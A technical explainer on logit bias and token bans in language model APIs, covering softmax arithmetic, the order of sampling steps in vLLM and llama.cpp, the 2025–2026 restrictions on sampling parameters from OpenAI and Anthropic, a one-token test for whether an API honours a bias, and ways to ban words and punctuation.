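# Logit bias and token banning in language model APIs, and providers' limits on their use

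## How a language model picks the next token, and what a bias changes

Logit bias is a setting in some language model APIs that lets a developer raise or lower the chance that a particular token appears in the output. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and before each one it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. The developer sends a list of tokens with a number for each, and the server adds those numbers to the logits before it picks the next token. A token ban is a bias so negative that the token in practice never appears.

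Logit bias reached commercial users with GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in a 2020 beta. On 2 August 2020 nickwalton00 (2020), posting for the makers of the text game AI Dungeon, wrote that they disabled certain tokens in the model's output, but did not name the parameter. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an undated post by Latitude, the company behind the game, names it and says the beta was six months old. AI21, another provider, later offered the same control for its Jurassic-2 models, as AI21's *Logit bias* describes. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat endpoint, gives a range of −100 to 100 in a copy of 26 November 2026, and warns that support for parameters differs between models. Latitude has since dropped the word-banning feature it built on logit bias, partly because newer models no longer support the setting, according to Latitude's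 *AI Dungeon Guidebook*.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, its token ID. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens. In Latitude's example, " Paris" with a leading space is token 6342, and "Paris" without one is token 40313. The lowercase " paris" has no token of its own, so GPT-3 builds it from " par" and "is". A bias on token 6342 therefore doesn't apply to the other two spellings.

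To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model has a vocabulary of only five tokens, listed below, and has read "Her pet is a". The logits are invented, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 7.00 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| dog | 6.12 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| rabbit | 5.21 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| parrot | 4.49 | 0.049 | −3.02 |
| walrus | 0.60 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

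The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. For the five pets, the powers are 1,097, 455, 183, 89 and 2. They add up to 1,826, and 1,097 / 1,826 is 0.60.

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026) state in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that, in exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The addition multiplies every power by the same factor, which the division cancels. If all five logits were 100 higher, "cat" would still have a probability of 0.60. "Cat" is about 2.4 times as likely as "dog" because its logit is 0.88 higher, and e^0.88 is about 2.4.

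A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. It is never positive, and it is closer to zero for more likely tokens. Each logprob in the table is the logit minus 7.51, the logarithm of the sum 1,826, so the difference between any two logprobs equals the difference between their logits. On models that support the option, users can request logprobs from OpenAI's chat endpoint for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

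### Greedy decoding, temperature and truncation

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so the sentence always ends in "cat". Sampling instead draws a token at random, weighted by probability. Several sampling parameters change the probabilities before the draw.

Temperature divides every logit by a number T. At T = 0.5 the gaps double, and "cat" rises from 0.60 to 0.83 while "dog" falls to 0.14. At T = 2 the gaps halve, and the five probabilities flatten to 0.42, 0.27, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.017, which makes "walrus" seventeen times more likely. Temperature never changes which token ranks first. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so engines use greedy decoding instead. vLLM, an open-source engine for serving models, does this for any temperature below 0.00001.

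Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. llama.cpp's *README.md*, the server documentation of another open-source engine, defines the common variants in a line each:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 only "cat" and "dog" remain, at 0.71 and 0.29 once their probabilities again add up to one.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities together reach p. With p = 0.9, "cat" and "dog" reach only 0.85, so "rabbit" stays in too.
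- Min-p sets a floor relative to the likeliest token. At llama.cpp's default of 0.05 the floor here is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, which removes only "walrus".

### What a bias does to a probability

Take a token with logit z and probability p, and add a bias b to its logit. Its power changes from e^z to e^(z+b), which is e^z · e^b, and the powers of all other tokens stay as they were. If S is the old sum of powers, the token's part of that sum was pS and is now pS·e^b. The rest is still (1 − p)S. Dividing the token's new part by the new total cancels S and leaves

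p_new = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b)

The same result is easier to remember in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The token's odds were p / (1 − p), and the bias multiplies them by e^b. A bias of −1 cuts the odds to 37% of their old value, whatever they were, and a bias of +5 multiplies them by 148. The change in probability depends on the starting point:

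| Bias | Starting at 0.60 ("cat") | Starting at 0.001 ("walrus") |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00007 | 0.00000005 |
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.000007 |
| −1 | 0.36 | 0.0004 |
| +1 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| +5 | 0.996 | 0.13 |
| +10 | 0.99997 | 0.96 |

When a bias lowers one token's probability, the probabilities of the other tokens rise in proportion to their original values. With a bias of −1 on "cat", "dog" rises from 0.25 to 0.40 and "rabbit" from 0.10 to 0.16. A bias on "cat" therefore cannot make "rabbit" more likely than "dog". If a request biases several tokens, each token's probability is multiplied by its own e^b and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, so giving every token the same bias has no effect.

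Latitude's post lists GPT-3's logprobs before and after a bias, so the formula can be tested on a real model. Asked for the capital of France, GPT-3 gave " Paris" a logprob of −0.88, a probability of 0.41. With a bias of −1 on that token, the formula predicts a probability of 0.21, and the API returned a logprob of −1.61, a probability of 0.20. The formula also predicts that the logprobs of the other four listed tokens should each rise by about 0.30, and they rose by between 0.26 and 0.31. The predictions are close but not exact, and the post doesn't explain the differences.

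The lower rows of the table also help explain an example in OpenAI's help article on the parameter, in which a recipe site wants the word "microwave" in its recipes. A bias of 1 often failed to produce the word, 10 produced it too often, and OpenAI settled on 5. The effect of a positive bias on a rare token is small at first and then climbs steeply, so the useful range is narrow. The bias also applies at every position in the text. A token with a probability of 0.001 at each of 200 positions would appear about 26 times under a bias of +5. That is too many for a recipe, so the word in OpenAI's example must have started far below 0.001 at most positions. The right value depends on the model and the text, and developers have to find it by trial and error.

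### The threshold under greedy decoding

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so a bias affects the output only if it changes which token that is. The logit for "cat" is 0.88 higher than the logit for "dog". A bias of −0.8 on "cat" lowers its probability from 0.60 to 0.40 but still leaves "cat" as the output on every run, while a bias of −0.9 changes the output to "dog" on every run. To get "walrus", the lowest token on the list, the developer must add more than 6.40 to its logit, the gap between "walrus" and "cat".

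The Paris request, which ran at temperature 0, shows the same threshold. GPT-3's second most likely token was "par", with a logprob 1.15 below that of " Paris". A difference in logprobs equals the difference in logits, so the bias of −1 was too small to close the gap, and the model still answered " Paris". When Latitude changed the bias to −10, GPT-3 instead wrote the lowercase " paris" as two tokens.

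A developer who tests a small bias at temperature 0 and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that the server ignored it.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The same bias, temperature and truncation settings give different results depending on the order in which the server applies them.

The simplest case is temperature, where the effect of a bias depends on whether the server adds it before or after dividing the scores by T. Suppose a request puts a bias of −1 on "cat" and sets T = 0.5. If the server adds the bias first, the division doubles it along with the scores, so it acts as −2 and "cat" has a probability of about 0.4. If the server divides first, the scores double but the bias stays at −1, as Chen and Gong note, and "cat" has a probability of 0.64.

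Whether the server adds the bias before or after truncation can make a larger difference. With top-k set to 2, a server that adds a bias of +7 to "walrus" before truncating raises its logit to 7.60, the highest of the five. A server that truncates first has already dropped "walrus", so no bias can restore it. The order also changes the effect of a ban. With a strong negative bias on "cat" and k = 2, a server that adds the bias first keeps "dog" and "rabbit" and samples from those two. A server that truncates first keeps "cat" and "dog", then makes "cat" almost impossible, so it returns "dog" almost every time.

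Providers of hosted models, which run on the provider's own servers, rarely publish their code. OpenAI's reference places the bias before sampling but gives no more detail. Anyone can check the order of the steps in an open engine. vLLM publishes the order with its sampler code, and its documentation for release 0.17.0 gives the same sequence. In llama.cpp, the code in *sampling.cpp* puts the logit bias first, before every step that the user can rearrange. The *llama-server* manual page, in a copy from August 2026, lists the default order of the remaining steps.

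| Step | vLLM | llama.cpp, default order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mask of allowed tokens, excluded words | Logit bias |
| 2 | Logit bias | Repetition penalties |
| 3 | Repetition penalties | Top-k, top-p, min-p |
| 4 | Temperature | Temperature |
| 5 | Min-p, top-k, top-p | Random draw |
| 6 | Random draw | |

The table leaves out some less common samplers. Both engines add the bias before truncation, so a positive bias can keep an unlikely token from being cut. They also add it before temperature, so the effective bias in the final draw is b/T. At llama.cpp's default temperature of 0.8, a bias of −1 acts as −1.25.

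The engines differ on whether they apply temperature before truncation, and this can change which tokens are possible. In the five-pet example, assume no bias, T = 2, top-p at 0.9 and no other truncation. vLLM flattens the probabilities first, so "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" total only 0.86 and "parrot" stays in. llama.cpp truncates the original probabilities, where the same three total 0.95, so it removes "parrot" before applying temperature. A developer who moves tuned parameters from one engine to the other will probably need to tune them again.

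The order of these steps also determines whether the returned logprobs reflect a bias. By default, vLLM computes logprobs from the raw logits, before applying any bias or penalty, so a token with a bias of −100 can still be listed with the probability it had before the ban. According to a comment in the code, vLLM's earlier sampler used the processed logits. The GPT-3 API in Latitude's example returned the biased values.

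### A bias of −100 and a true mask

A bias of −100 multiplies a token's odds by e^−100, roughly 4 × 10^−44. If "cat" starts at a probability of 0.60, no realistic number of requests would produce it under this bias. At a temperature of 2, the bias acts as −50, and the factor is still only about 2 × 10^−22. Weaker biases are less reliable than they look. A bias of −5 lowers "cat" from 0.60 to 0.01, but over 100 positions where its probability would otherwise be 0.60, the chance of at least one "cat" is 63%.

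A mask sets the logit to minus infinity instead. Since e^−∞ is zero, the token's probability is exactly zero, and no finite bias added afterwards can raise it. vLLM masks every token outside a list of allowed ones. In llama.cpp, the option to ignore the end-of-text token gives that token a bias of minus infinity, which acts as a mask.

Because probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, a bias of −100 works as a ban only when some other token's logit remains well above the banned one's. Adding −100 to all five pets leaves their probabilities unchanged. A more realistic case is constrained decoding, in which the server masks, at each step, every token that would break a given format or grammar. If the grammar allows only "cat" and "dog" at some point, and the developer has put −100 on both, the model still writes one of them, with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. If the grammar allows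 only "cat", the model is certain to write it despite the −100 bias.

llama.cpp's code shows how this can happen in practice. Unless the caller asks for the grammar to come first, llama.cpp draws a token through the normal chain and then checks it against the grammar. If the token does not fit, the engine restores the original logits, masks everything the grammar forbids and runs the whole chain again, bias included. On that second pass the mask has already narrowed the field, and the bias can only shift probability among the tokens that remain.

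OpenAI's help article describes −100 as blocking a token "in most cases". The distinction hardly matters for ordinary text, but a developer who needs a ban to hold without exception needs to know which of the two the server applies.

### A fixed bias and a bias recomputed at every step

The logit bias in a hosted API is a single map from token IDs to numbers, sent with the request. The server adds the same numbers to those tokens' logits at every position in the output. A developer can use it to make "cat" rarer throughout a story, but not to allow the word once and then forbid it, or to forbid it only inside a list.

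An engine that recomputes the adjustment before each token has no such limit. vLLM's *Logits Processors* describes a logits processor as code that receives the logits at every step, can read the tokens generated so far, and returns changed logits. One example masks everything except the end-of-text token after a certain number of steps, which forces the answer to stop. For the pets, a processor could leave the logit for "cat" unchanged until the word has appeared once, then mask it from then on. Constrained decoding also uses this kind of mask, since the set of permitted tokens changes with each token written.

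vLLM also separates processors that can change the highest-ranked token from those that cannot. Min-p removes only tokens far below the top, so when every request in a batch uses greedy decoding the engine skips it to save computation. It cannot skip the logit bias, which may put a different token first. Users can write processors of their own and load them when the engine starts, without touching its source code, as vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* explains. This presupposes control of the engine, which in general means an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

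Hosted APIs offer some built-in adjustments that depend on the text so far. OpenAI's frequency penalty lowers a token's score according to how often it has already appeared, and the presence penalty lowers it according to whether it has appeared at all. The developer can set the strength of each penalty from −2 to 2 but cannot apply it only to chosen tokens. If an API accepts logit bias and lets the developer supply the beginning of the answer, the developer can change the bias on chosen tokens as the text develops by requesting one token at a time and sending a new bias map with each request. This is slower because each output token needs its own call.

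## Checking whether an API accepts logit bias

Whether a hosted model responds to logit bias depends on the model, the endpoint and possibly how much the model reasons before it answers. As of late November 2026, OpenAI still documents the setting for Chat Completions, its older text-generation endpoint. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the newer Responses endpoint, does not list it. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the Claude API record the removal of several related controls from recent models but do not mention logit bias. Because the documentation has gaps and some services accept a setting without applying it, developers who rely on logit bias need to test it.

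The table below covers OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Google, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and the companies that host open-weight models set their own rules, and developers can check those APIs with the test described later in this section. A host's API might not offer logit bias even if the host uses an engine that supports it, such as vLLM.

In the table, "prefill" is text that the developer writes as the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. "Reasoning effort" sets how much hidden reasoning a model does before it answers, and "none" switches that reasoning off.

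| Endpoint or model | Date | Logit bias | Logprobs | Temperature, top-p | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | 26 Nov 2026 | Documented, varies by model | Documented, varies by model | Documented, varies by model | No setting listed |
| Responses | 25 Nov 2026 | No parameter | Documented | Documented | No setting listed |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | After 26 Oct 2026 | Not stated | No | No | Not stated |
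| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | After 26 Oct 2026 | Not stated | Only at effort "none" | Only at effort "none" | Not stated |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 Oct 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Can return an error | Can return an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Default values only | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
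| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Default values only | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 Nov 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

### OpenAI's two endpoints

OpenAI's Chat Completions reference directs developers to a separate guide for the settings that reasoning models don't support. A few restrictions also appear in the reference itself. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini don't support `stop`, which ends the output at a chosen string, and newer models reject `n`, the number of alternative answers, even when it equals 1.

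The `logit_bias` entry lists no model restrictions, but that is weak evidence that the setting works on every model. The entries for temperature, top-p and logprobs list none either, yet OpenAI has withdrawn all three from GPT-6 models when reasoning is on.

OpenAI's Chat Completions API accepts logit bias, but its Responses API does not. Responses also lacks the frequency and presence penalties, though it keeps temperature, top-p and logprobs. OpenAI recommends Responses for new projects, so developers who follow that advice start without logit bias or the penalties.

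### What the GPT-6 models leave for agents

According to OpenAI's model guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from requests that use any reasoning effort other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so these three settings are never available on those models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same restrictions for Astra in its 3 September 2026 release entry.

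GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none" as an effort setting. But GPT-6.1 Terra defaults to medium effort, so a request that sets a temperature without setting the effort uses an unsupported combination.

None of these OpenAI pages states whether any GPT-6 model applies `logit_bias` at effort "none". The guide's list of parameters to remove omits it at every effort level, which could mean that the models still support it or only that OpenAI left out a little-used parameter. The list therefore doesn't settle the question for Astra either. Support is more plausible at "none" than at higher efforts because logprobs and temperature remain available there, but only a test can confirm it.

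Agents built on OpenAI's Responses API can't use logit bias. An agent is a system in which a model calls tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and acts on the results. OpenAI has moved most tool calling to Responses, but it supports logit bias only in Chat Completions.

| Model | Released (2026) | Effort "none" | Tool calls in Chat Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | No | No |
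| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | Yes | Only at "none" |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Yes | Only at "none" |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Not stated | No |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Not stated | No |

Of these seven models, only GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call tools on an endpoint that documents logit bias, and only with reasoning switched off. Using a bias there also depends on whether the two models support the parameter. An agent built on any of the other five has to use Responses for tool calls, so it cannot send a bias with them.

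Developers can partly work around this in two ways. They can run the agent through Responses and send its final text to a model in Chat Completions, where a bias might still apply. This adds a call, and the bias affects only the last step. They can also describe the tools in an ordinary prompt and parse the model's written answer, which keeps the whole agent in Chat Completions but gives up the built-in tool format. Both workarounds require a model that passes the test.

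### How Anthropic narrowed its controls

Anthropic was still adding controls to its API in early 2025. On 15 January it allowed developers to prefill answers in requests that use tools. On 22 May it let them set top-p between 0.95 and 1 while a model used extended thinking, Anthropic's name for hidden reasoning. The same update lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99, though developers could set it back to 0.999.

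The restrictions began on 5 August 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1, which accepts temperature or top-p in a request, but not both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed on 29 September with the same rule. Anthropic calls this a breaking change in its migration guide and warns that a request written for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with both settings returns an error on the newer model. At this stage, developers could still choose any temperature if they did not also set top-p.

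Anthropic next removed prefill, launching Claude Opus 4.6 without it on 5 February 2026. A request that ends with a partly written answer now returns a 400 (invalid request) error, according to *Claude 4.6 的新功能*, the Chinese version of Anthropic's page on the release. Anthropic suggests using structured outputs and system prompt instructions instead. Prefill had been useful for token-level control because it fixed the opening words of an answer exactly, without adjusting probabilities. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, also reject it.

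Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, removed custom sampling. The Anthropic entry for that date mentions only "API breaking changes" and links to a migration guide. According to the 28 May entry for Claude Opus 4.8, a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns a 400 error, as it does on Opus 4.7. The same rule has applied to Claude Sonnet 5 since 30 June. Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, extended the restrictions to Anthropic's smaller models, so code written for Haiku 4.5 can fail on the new model because of a sampling parameter or a prefill.

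The rule applies to non-default values. The API's default temperature is 1, so a program that always sends a temperature of 1 should keep working on Opus 4.8. To check whether the model accepts other temperatures, a developer has to send a different value.

Anthropic has also withdrawn forced tool use, which requires the model to call a tool instead of replying in text. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected it from 1 September 2026, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 followed later that month. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives the exact error text and notes that the token-counting endpoint applies the same check, so a developer can test whether a model accepts forced tool use without generating an answer.

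Anthropic doesn't explain in its release notes or on the Claude 4.6 page why it removed prefill and custom sampling. It did explain a smaller change in May 2025, when it lowered the default top-p to improve answers and reduce tool errors. The closest it comes to explaining the later removals is the 20 August 2026 entry for version 1.0 of its Python library, which drops temperature, top-p and top-k from the methods for sending messages. The entry groups them with other "long-deprecated" features but doesn't explain why Anthropic deprecated them.

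Some older models still accept the settings. In a note of 3 November 2026 on text watermarks, Anthropic warns that output from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark if the request sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, which implies that the model still accepts such values. The number of such models is falling, however. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and plans to retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November.

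Developers can look up some restrictions automatically through Anthropic's Models API, which lists each model's capabilities. Fields added in October 2026 show which thinking modes and server tools a model accepts. Those fields don't cover sampling parameters or prefill, so developers still have to read the migration guides or send a request to see whether the API accepts them.

### A test with one token

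The simplest reliable test is to put a bias of +100 on one harmless token. This multiplies the token's odds by e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, so a server that applies the bias should choose the token practically every time. A ban is harder to interpret, since the token might be missing only because the model was unlikely to produce it anyway. A small bias may not change which token ranks first.

1. Choose the model, endpoint and reasoning effort that the application will use. If the model supports effort "none", test that setting first.
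2. Write a prompt with a short answer, such as a request to name one common pet in a single word. Pick a plausible but less likely answer, such as " rabbit", and look up its token ID in the model's own tokenizer. If the word takes several tokens, pick another.
3. Send the prompt five times without a bias. Limit the output to about 20 tokens and leave out all other optional settings except the effort.
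4. Send it five more times with `logit_bias` set to 100 for that token ID, and change nothing else.
5. Compare the two sets of answers.

| Result | What the biased requests return |
|---|---|
| Honoured | The chosen token, usually repeated up to the output limit |
| Rejected | An error that names `logit_bias` as unsupported |
| Silently ignored | Normal answers, like those without the bias |
| Honoured, but with the wrong token ID | A different token, repeated up to the output limit |

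The model cannot stop because the bias applies at every position and the token that ends the answer has no bias, so the output limit is needed to cap the cost. Repetition also makes coincidence unlikely. If "rabbit" has a probability of 0.10 without a bias, the model will sometimes choose it anyway, but it will almost never fill 20 positions with it.

If all five biased runs produce a single "rabbit" followed by a normal ending, this suggests that the server truncates the candidate tokens before it adds the bias. "Rabbit" is a plausible first token, so it survives truncation and the bias then gets it selected. A second "rabbit" is implausible, so truncation removes it before the bias is added. The test token should therefore be a plausible answer, because a server that truncates first would seem to ignore a bias on an unlikely one.

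It is easy to use the wrong token ID because providers change tokenizers between models. GPT-3's ID for " Paris" may stand for something unrelated in another vocabulary. Tokenizers also change within a product line. Claude Sonnet 5 has a new tokenizer that, according to Anthropic, produces about 30% more tokens for the same text than its predecessor's. A wrong ID is obvious from the output when the bias is +100, but if a developer bans the wrong ID, the model will keep writing the word they meant to block, and they might conclude that the API ignored the request.

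An API that accepts logit bias may still return a 400 error because of an invalid token ID or another parameter in the same request, which is why the test leaves out temperature and top-p. The error may also come from the developer's own software. For example, after Anthropic removed temperature from its Python library, a call that passes it as a named argument should fail before any request is sent, even if the model accepts the setting. A direct web request avoids this problem.

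Hidden reasoning complicates the test further. In Chat Completions the output limit includes reasoning tokens, so a model may use all 20 tokens before it writes a visible word. If the answers are empty both with and without the bias, the limit is too low, which a developer can check using the reasoning token count OpenAI returns with each response. OpenAI doesn't document whether a bias also applies to the reasoning. If it does, the model could use all 20 tokens repeating "rabbit" in its hidden reasoning, and only the biased answers would be empty. A developer who sees that pattern should repeat the test with a higher limit before classifying the result.

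Logprobs are a poor substitute for reading the output, because some engines, including vLLM by default, compute them before they apply the bias.

Once a model passes, a developer who plans to ban words should also test a negative bias by asking the model to repeat "rabbit", then making the same request with −100 on the tokens it used. The model should then produce something else, though it may still write "rabbit" with different tokens.

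### The same setting through different routes

The result can also depend on the service that carries the request. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models from many providers, says that temperature, top-p and top-k are "silently ignored" for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's own API returns an error for non-default values on both models, so OpenRouter presumably removes the settings before forwarding the request.

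Users of Cursor, a code editor, encountered the error because Cursor was still sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. This was a bug in the editor, according to a reply on Cursor's behalf in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

Ignoring an unsupported setting, as OpenRouter does, keeps old programs running, which suits a developer who set a temperature years ago and no longer cares about it. It is worse for a researcher comparing several temperatures, because every run would use the same sampling and any differences between them would be noise. An error stops the program, but the developer learns that the setting is no longer supported. Ignoring a token ban without warning would be more serious than ignoring a temperature, since an application might depend on the ban to keep certain words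 out of its output.

Testing temperature takes more runs than testing logit bias, because no temperature forces a particular token. A tester can set the temperature to 0 and repeat a question that normally gets varied answers. Suppose a model answers "cat" 60% of the time at its default temperature. If the server ignores the setting, the chance of 20 "cat" answers in a row is 0.6^20, or about 0.00004, so 20 identical answers are good evidence that the setting works. Varied answers are weaker evidence that the server ignores it, because a server can produce small differences between runs even at temperature 0.

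Error messages don't always reach the person who can act on them. In the thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained that most requests to the model were failing. The user quoted an error from 20 June 2026: "This model does not support assistant message prefill." They couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed its API or Antigravity had changed its requests. Opus 4.6 had lacked prefill since its launch in February, so the likelier cause is a change in Antigravity or in the service between Antigravity and Anthropic.

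A test result therefore applies to one model, endpoint, effort level and route, and it can go out of date. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its users' reasoning effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. It then began passing the setting to Anthropic, so an unchanged program could start getting different answers. OpenAI regularly moves the name `chat-latest` to a new model, so a bias that works under that name today may fail after the next update. Developers who depend on logit bias can request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and can rerun the +100 test automatically on a schedule and before every change of model or route.

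## Banning a word or phrase

APIs with logit bias accept token IDs, so a developer who wants to ban a word has to find the tokens a model could use to write it. There are usually several, and banning them can also block other words. The steps below assume that the model has passed the +100 test.

1. Choose the tokenizer of the exact model in the request.
2. List the forms of the word: with and without a leading space, in lower case and capitals, in the plural and other inflections, and joined to punctuation.
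3. Convert each form to token IDs, then convert the IDs back to text to check them. Separate the forms that take one token from those that take several.
4. Search the tokenizer's whole vocabulary for other tokens that contain the word.
5. Set a bias of −100 on each single-token form and on the tokens from step 4 that the application can do without.
6. Send prompts that invite the word.
7. Count the answers that still contain the word, and check what the ban does to answers that have nothing to do with it.

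Banning even a few words can require many token IDs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists 19 for a few English swearwords, eight of them for a single verb. The IDs cover forms with and without a leading space, in lower case and capitals, and with endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". The printed list gives text for only 18 of the 19 IDs, an error that converting every ID back to text would catch.

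Step 4 needs some judgement with short words. A search for "cat" also finds tokens for "category" and "education", which most applications need.

A ban needs to be tested with prompts that call for the banned word, because a model may never use the word in ordinary conversation. To test a ban on "rabbit", a developer could ask which long-eared animal lives in a burrow, or ask for the word outright. The developer should then search the finished text for the word, ignoring capitals, because a search for the banned token IDs would miss a "rabbit" that the model built from other tokens. If 300 such answers contain no "rabbit", the leak rate on these prompts is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would give 300 clean answers only about 5% of the time.

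To measure the damage from a ban, the developer can run unrelated prompts with and without it and look for misspellings, missing words and odd phrasing. Adding a few tasks that need the banned word, such as summarising an article about rabbits, also helps.

### OpenAI's "time" example

OpenAI's help article on logit bias demonstrates a ban with the prompt "Once upon a", which a model will very probably continue with " time". The article lists the token ID 2435 for "time" and 640 for " time" with a leading space. With a bias of −100 on both tokens, the model instead continues with "midnight dreary", from the opening line of Poe's *The Raven*.

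These IDs probably don't belong to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model named in the code. OpenAI introduces the example as a call to the Completions endpoint, which served GPT-3, but the code calls the newer chat endpoint. The two models also have different vocabularies. GPT-3 had around 50,000 tokens, while the highest valid ID for gpt-3.5-turbo is 101,281, according to an error message that a developer quotes in the forum thread *Gpt4o logit_bias maximum value is too low?*. OpenAI most likely updated the model name and kept the old IDs. The code also lacks a comma and a brace, so it would not run as printed.

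A developer can check the ID by encoding " time" with the tokenizer for gpt-3.5-turbo and comparing the result with 640. If the IDs came from a different tokenizer, the API would not return an error, because 640 and 2435 are valid in both vocabularies. It would ban two unrelated tokens, and the story would still begin "Once upon a time".

Even with the right IDs, the list leaves out "Time", " Time" and " times", which don't matter for this prompt but would in a longer story. OpenAI's next example tries to ban "pot" from a recipe using only the ID 1787. That ID can stand for "pot" or " pot" but not both, and the model can still produce the plural.

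### Brackets and LaTeX markers

Punctuation is harder to ban than words because tokenizers often join it to neighboring characters. A square bracket may have one token by itself, another with a space in front, another with a line break, and many more with parentheses and quotation marks. A quotation mark may share a token with the first letter of the quoted word. Developers who ban only the tokens for the plain bracket and the bracket with a space in front can therefore still get brackets in the output.

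The developer who started the forum thread wanted to keep LaTeX, a markup language for mathematics, out of GPT-4o's answers. They set a bias of −100 on token ID 112251, the marker "\\(" that opens a formula, and on ID 46352, the same marker after a space. The model could still use any longer token that contains the marker, or open a formula with a dollar sign, which LaTeX also accepts.

The thread itself is about a different problem: the API suddenly rejected the request with an error that gave 100,257 as the highest valid ID. Another developer found that a dated version of GPT-4o accepted the same ID and gpt-3.5-turbo rejected it. The first developer's calls later worked again without any change on their side, and they attributed the error to a faulty update at OpenAI. An error like this suggests that the server is checking the request against a different model's tokenizer.

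Searching the whole vocabulary, as in step 4, finds the joined tokens, but there may be hundreds for a bracket. It is usually easier to let the model write the character and remove it from the finished text. This works well for brackets and LaTeX markers, because the sentence normally still makes sense without them, but less well for words.

### How bans fail

| Sign in the output | Likely cause | Remedy |
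|---|---|---|
| The banned word still appears | The model writes it with other tokens | Search the text and ban the whole string |
| A synonym or a foreign word appears | The ban covers the word but not its meaning | Change the prompt, or accept the substitute |
| Unrelated words disappear or come out misspelt | The banned token also begins other words | Ban the full sequence of tokens |
| Every answer runs to the output limit | The list includes the token that ends the answer | Remove that token from the list |

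A model can usually write the same letters using different sequences of tokens. When Latitude banned the capitalised word, GPT-3 wrote " paris" from two tokens, and it could in principle spell out almost any word from shorter tokens. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) convert each finished text back to its standard tokens before checking it, so they detect a banned expression however the model split it.

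In inflected languages, a model can also get around a ban by producing a different form of the banned word. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) banned words from English-to-Czech translations and found that the models often did this. Training the models on word stems instead of dictionary forms reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

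When a word is banned, a synonym may be what the developer wants. For example, if "pot" is banned because a cook doesn't have one, the cook can use the saucepan that OpenAI's model suggests instead. But if the developer wants to keep a subject out of the conversation, the ban fails when the model uses a synonym.

Banning a word that spans several tokens causes the most unintended blocking. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" blocks "catatonic" and every other word that begins with that token. A developer who has only a fixed bias map can ban "atonic" instead, since far fewer words contain it. The model may then write "cat" and have to finish the word another way, so this needs testing too.

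Some tokenizers add a start or end marker to every text they encode. A script that bans every ID such a tokenizer returns can accidentally ban the end token, which the model needs in order to stop.

### Banning a sequence of tokens

Open inference libraries can ban a sequence without banning each token in it. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) describe a simple version in *RealToxicityPrompts*, built with the Transformers library. They encoded each banned word as a sequence of tokens, then during generation set a token's logit to minus infinity only if that token would complete one of the sequences. If "catatonic" is banned and splits into "cat" and "atonic", the engine masks "atonic" only when the text so far ends in "cat", and "cat" stays available everywhere.

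A fixed bias map can't ban a word or phrase that spans several tokens without also affecting other text that uses those tokens. On an open-weight model, one way to ban only the full sequence is vLLM's `bad_words` setting.

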